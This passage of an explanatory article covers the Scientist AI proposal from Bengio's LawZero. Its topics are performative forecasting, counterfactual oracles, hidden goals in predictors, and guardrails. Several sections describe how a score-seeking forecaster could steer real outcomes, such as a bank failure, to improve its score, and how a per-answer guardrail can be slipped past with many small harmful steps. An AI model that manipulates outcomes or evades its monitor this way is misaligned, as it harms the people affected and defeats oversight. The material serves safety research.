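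Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to do this work. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero began with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a larger version.

The 2026 paper is a theoretical argument. It specifies what the data preparation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves testing its main assumptions to future work. In the paper's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero says that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but nobody has yet established that a real system would meet them.

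Researchers can already test ordinary language models for some of the intended properties. If a model gives a 30 percent chance of flu, an 80 percent chance of fever with flu and a 10 percent chance of fever without it, it should put the chance of fever at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 percent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests frontier models for this kind of consistency when they have to infer the hidden cause from evidence in the prompt. A model could pass even if its estimate of the chance of flu were wrong. Unlike the tested models, Scientist AI is trained with a penalty for such inconsistencies.

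### When a forecast changes the outcome

Any predictor that earns a score for accuracy has a further problem if people act on what it says. Suppose a bank's customers read a public forecast q of the chance that the bank will fail, and some of them withdraw their money. The bank then fails with probability

p = 0.1 + 0.8q

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after people have read it. Here the only such forecast is 50 percent. The table shows the expected Brier loss for five possible forecasts.

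| Public forecast | Chance of failure | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The self-consistent forecast gets the worst score. A system trained for the best score would announce 0 or 100 percent, which score equally well, even though announcing 0 leaves the bank fairly safe and announcing 100 nearly guarantees its collapse. Like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, the system does well by making its observations easier to predict, and here it needs only a channel that accurately relays its forecasts to the public.

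Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study performative forecasts, which influence their own outcomes. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only self-consistent forecast scores worse than some other forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent is almost never both self-consistent and the best-scoring one. A proper score is nearly flat around the honest forecast, so a small departure lowers the score very little, while the resulting shift in the outcome can raise it by more.

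They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, their bound becomes

error ≤ influence × |q − 0.5|

where influence is the most that the chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. For the bank, influence is 0.8, so the error could be up to 40 points, though it is actually 10. With an influence of 0.1, the error could never exceed 5 points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common.

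Their own example is a bank run whose probability is

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

In this case, three forecasts of the chance of a run are self-consistent: 10, 60 and 90 percent. The Brier score, however, favors the harmful direction, because a forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement makes a run 94.6 percent likely and gives an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10 percent.

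### Changing the score or the training

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-consistent one, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. One rule that does this for the first bank gives

e^(100q) × (1 + 100(1 − q)) if the bank fails, and e^(100q) × (1 − 100q) if it doesn't

The best forecast is then 54 percent, and the actual chance of failure is 53.2 percent. But this rule penalizes a small error near 100 percent about e^100 times as much as the same error near zero, so training on it would teach a model almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are more than two possible outcomes.

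Developers can instead train the forecaster to match the outcomes it observes, without rewarding it for changing them. If its first forecast for the first bank is 100 percent, the bank fails 90 percent of the time, so training moves the forecast to 90. Later forecasts fall to 82 percent, then about 76, and approach 50. For the second bank, the same procedure leads to a forecast of 10 percent if the first forecast is below 60, and 90 percent if it is above. The final forecast is accurate either way, but the arbitrary first forecast determines whether a run is likely.

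### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Now and then, a device hides the oracle's answer from everyone until the outcome is known. The oracle earns a reward only on these occasions. A rewarded answer can't have influenced anybody, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

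Suppose the first bank would have a 20 percent chance of failing if no forecast were published. The counterfactual oracle reports 20 percent, but once customers read this, the chance rises to 26 percent. The forecast is correct only for a world in which it isn't published, and the gap between the two probabilities grows with the forecast's influence.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes that the answers will prove false because people acted on them. An oracle whose answers must still be true after people respond might not mention a danger they would avert.

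If the device hides one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only one question in 100, and its users go without help on that question. The guarantee also requires tasks to be episodic, meaning that the oracle's reward for one question doesn't depend on later ones. Using several oracles takes extra precautions, since hiding one oracle's answer doesn't help if people read another's.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* limits the erasures to the model that the oracle plans with. Users see every answer, but the oracle's forecasts depend on how well it models a world in which nobody reads them, and ordinary use provides no direct observations of that world.

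### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

Scientist AI handles the problem by treating its own published forecast as an intervention. A forecast that a bank will fail is usually evidence about the bank, because forecasters tend to issue it when the accounts look bad. If someone sets the forecast by hand, it is not evidence about the accounts, but it can still frighten customers. The predictor learns to answer questions about forecasts set this way, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the public forecast were set to 30 percent.

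The scaffold can then look for a forecast that the predictor would still give after that forecast is published. For the first bank, it finds 50 percent. For the second, it finds three candidates and has to choose one by explicit rules that people can audit. It might pick 10 percent because that forecast leads to the least harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies multiple self-consistent forecasts, notes that this design moves the choice from the predictor to the scaffold.

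That is an improvement, because people can read the scaffold's rules and argue about them. But publishing any of the three forecasts still affects the bank, and somebody has to decide which effect is acceptable. The predictor also needs data on how people respond to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations where forecasts can influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is an open question how well what the predictor learns this way would apply to a real bank run.

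Some cases have no self-consistent forecast. If a government rescues the bank whenever the forecast is 50 percent or higher, the chance of failure might be 80 percent when the forecast is below 50 percent and 20 percent otherwise. The scaffold would have to publish a forecast that was wrong by its own calculations, or publish none.

### Goals inside the predictor

A network that never earns a reward for affecting the world might still develop a goal by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer, and that each extra bit halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits would divide the weight by 1,024. The agenda would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. These are reasons to expect few such theories in the world model, but the goal could instead lie in the network that approximates the calculation,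 where a theory's length matters less directly.

The 2026 paper addresses the network itself. It defines a dangerous predictor as one that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much even behind its guardrail, and proves that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks at any level of training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small enough.

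Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental health chatbot to illustrate why R might be tiny. Gradually harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But the mistakes could have a common cause, since a predictor that wrongly treated slow emotional influence as harmless might make all of them. The theorem doesn't assume independence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Tests could show that R is too large, but couldn't by themselves prove that it is small.

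They also argue that the system's explanations would expose many hidden motives, because the probabilities in an explanation must be consistent with each other and contribute to the final answer. They concede that a network might hold information that it never states.

### Users who want an agent

A user can turn a predictor with no goals of its own into an agent by repeatedly asking it what someone with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and telling it the result. The proposed defense is to have a second Scientist AI estimate the harm from each answer and withhold the dangerous ones. The proposal also includes laws and treaties, because technical measures can't stop every misuse.

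Checking answers one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.2 or more. Twenty answers that each add 0.1 would all pass, and if their effects add up, they would multiply the odds of harm by about 7.4, raising a 1 percent risk to about 7 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget for a series of answers but leave the details to future work.

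### Confident mistakes

The system can only approximate the average over theories, and its search may miss a good one. If it never found the second theory of the drug trial, it would report a 10 percent chance of liver damage instead of 50. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. It proposes giving the system all existing scientific theories, so that it at least doesn't overlook ideas people have already had. It also proposes error estimates, which would make the guardrail more cautious when the system is unsure. These estimates help less with theories the system has never considered.

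Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors become vanishingly rare with enough training. A confident error is one where the system is nearly certain of an answer but the exact Bayesian calculation doesn't support that certainty. The proof assumes that the system's answers converge to that calculation on the questions users ask. It doesn't establish how much training is enough, and after any finite amount the system can still give confidently wrong answers to a small share of questions. The exact calculation can also be wrong if the data are poor.

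### Competing with agents

Developers may prefer agents trained for reward because those agents get more work done. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor can keep all of a language model's predictive ability, since the labels on its data only add information. In principle, one could recover ordinary next-word predictions from its answers. They haven't tested whether existing training methods preserve this ability, and carrying out a long task takes more than predicting well.

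Some valuable work needs little more than prediction. In research, the system could estimate which experiment would best distinguish competing theories, and people could run it. For other work, the scaffold would have to propose actions and submit each one to the guardrail. This takes extra computation, and the guardrail may block useful actions.

A guardrail has to interpret what an agent is doing, though it doesn't have to do the agent's job. Bengio told reporters that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero plans to find backers who can pay for training at the scale of the leading models, according to TRT World.
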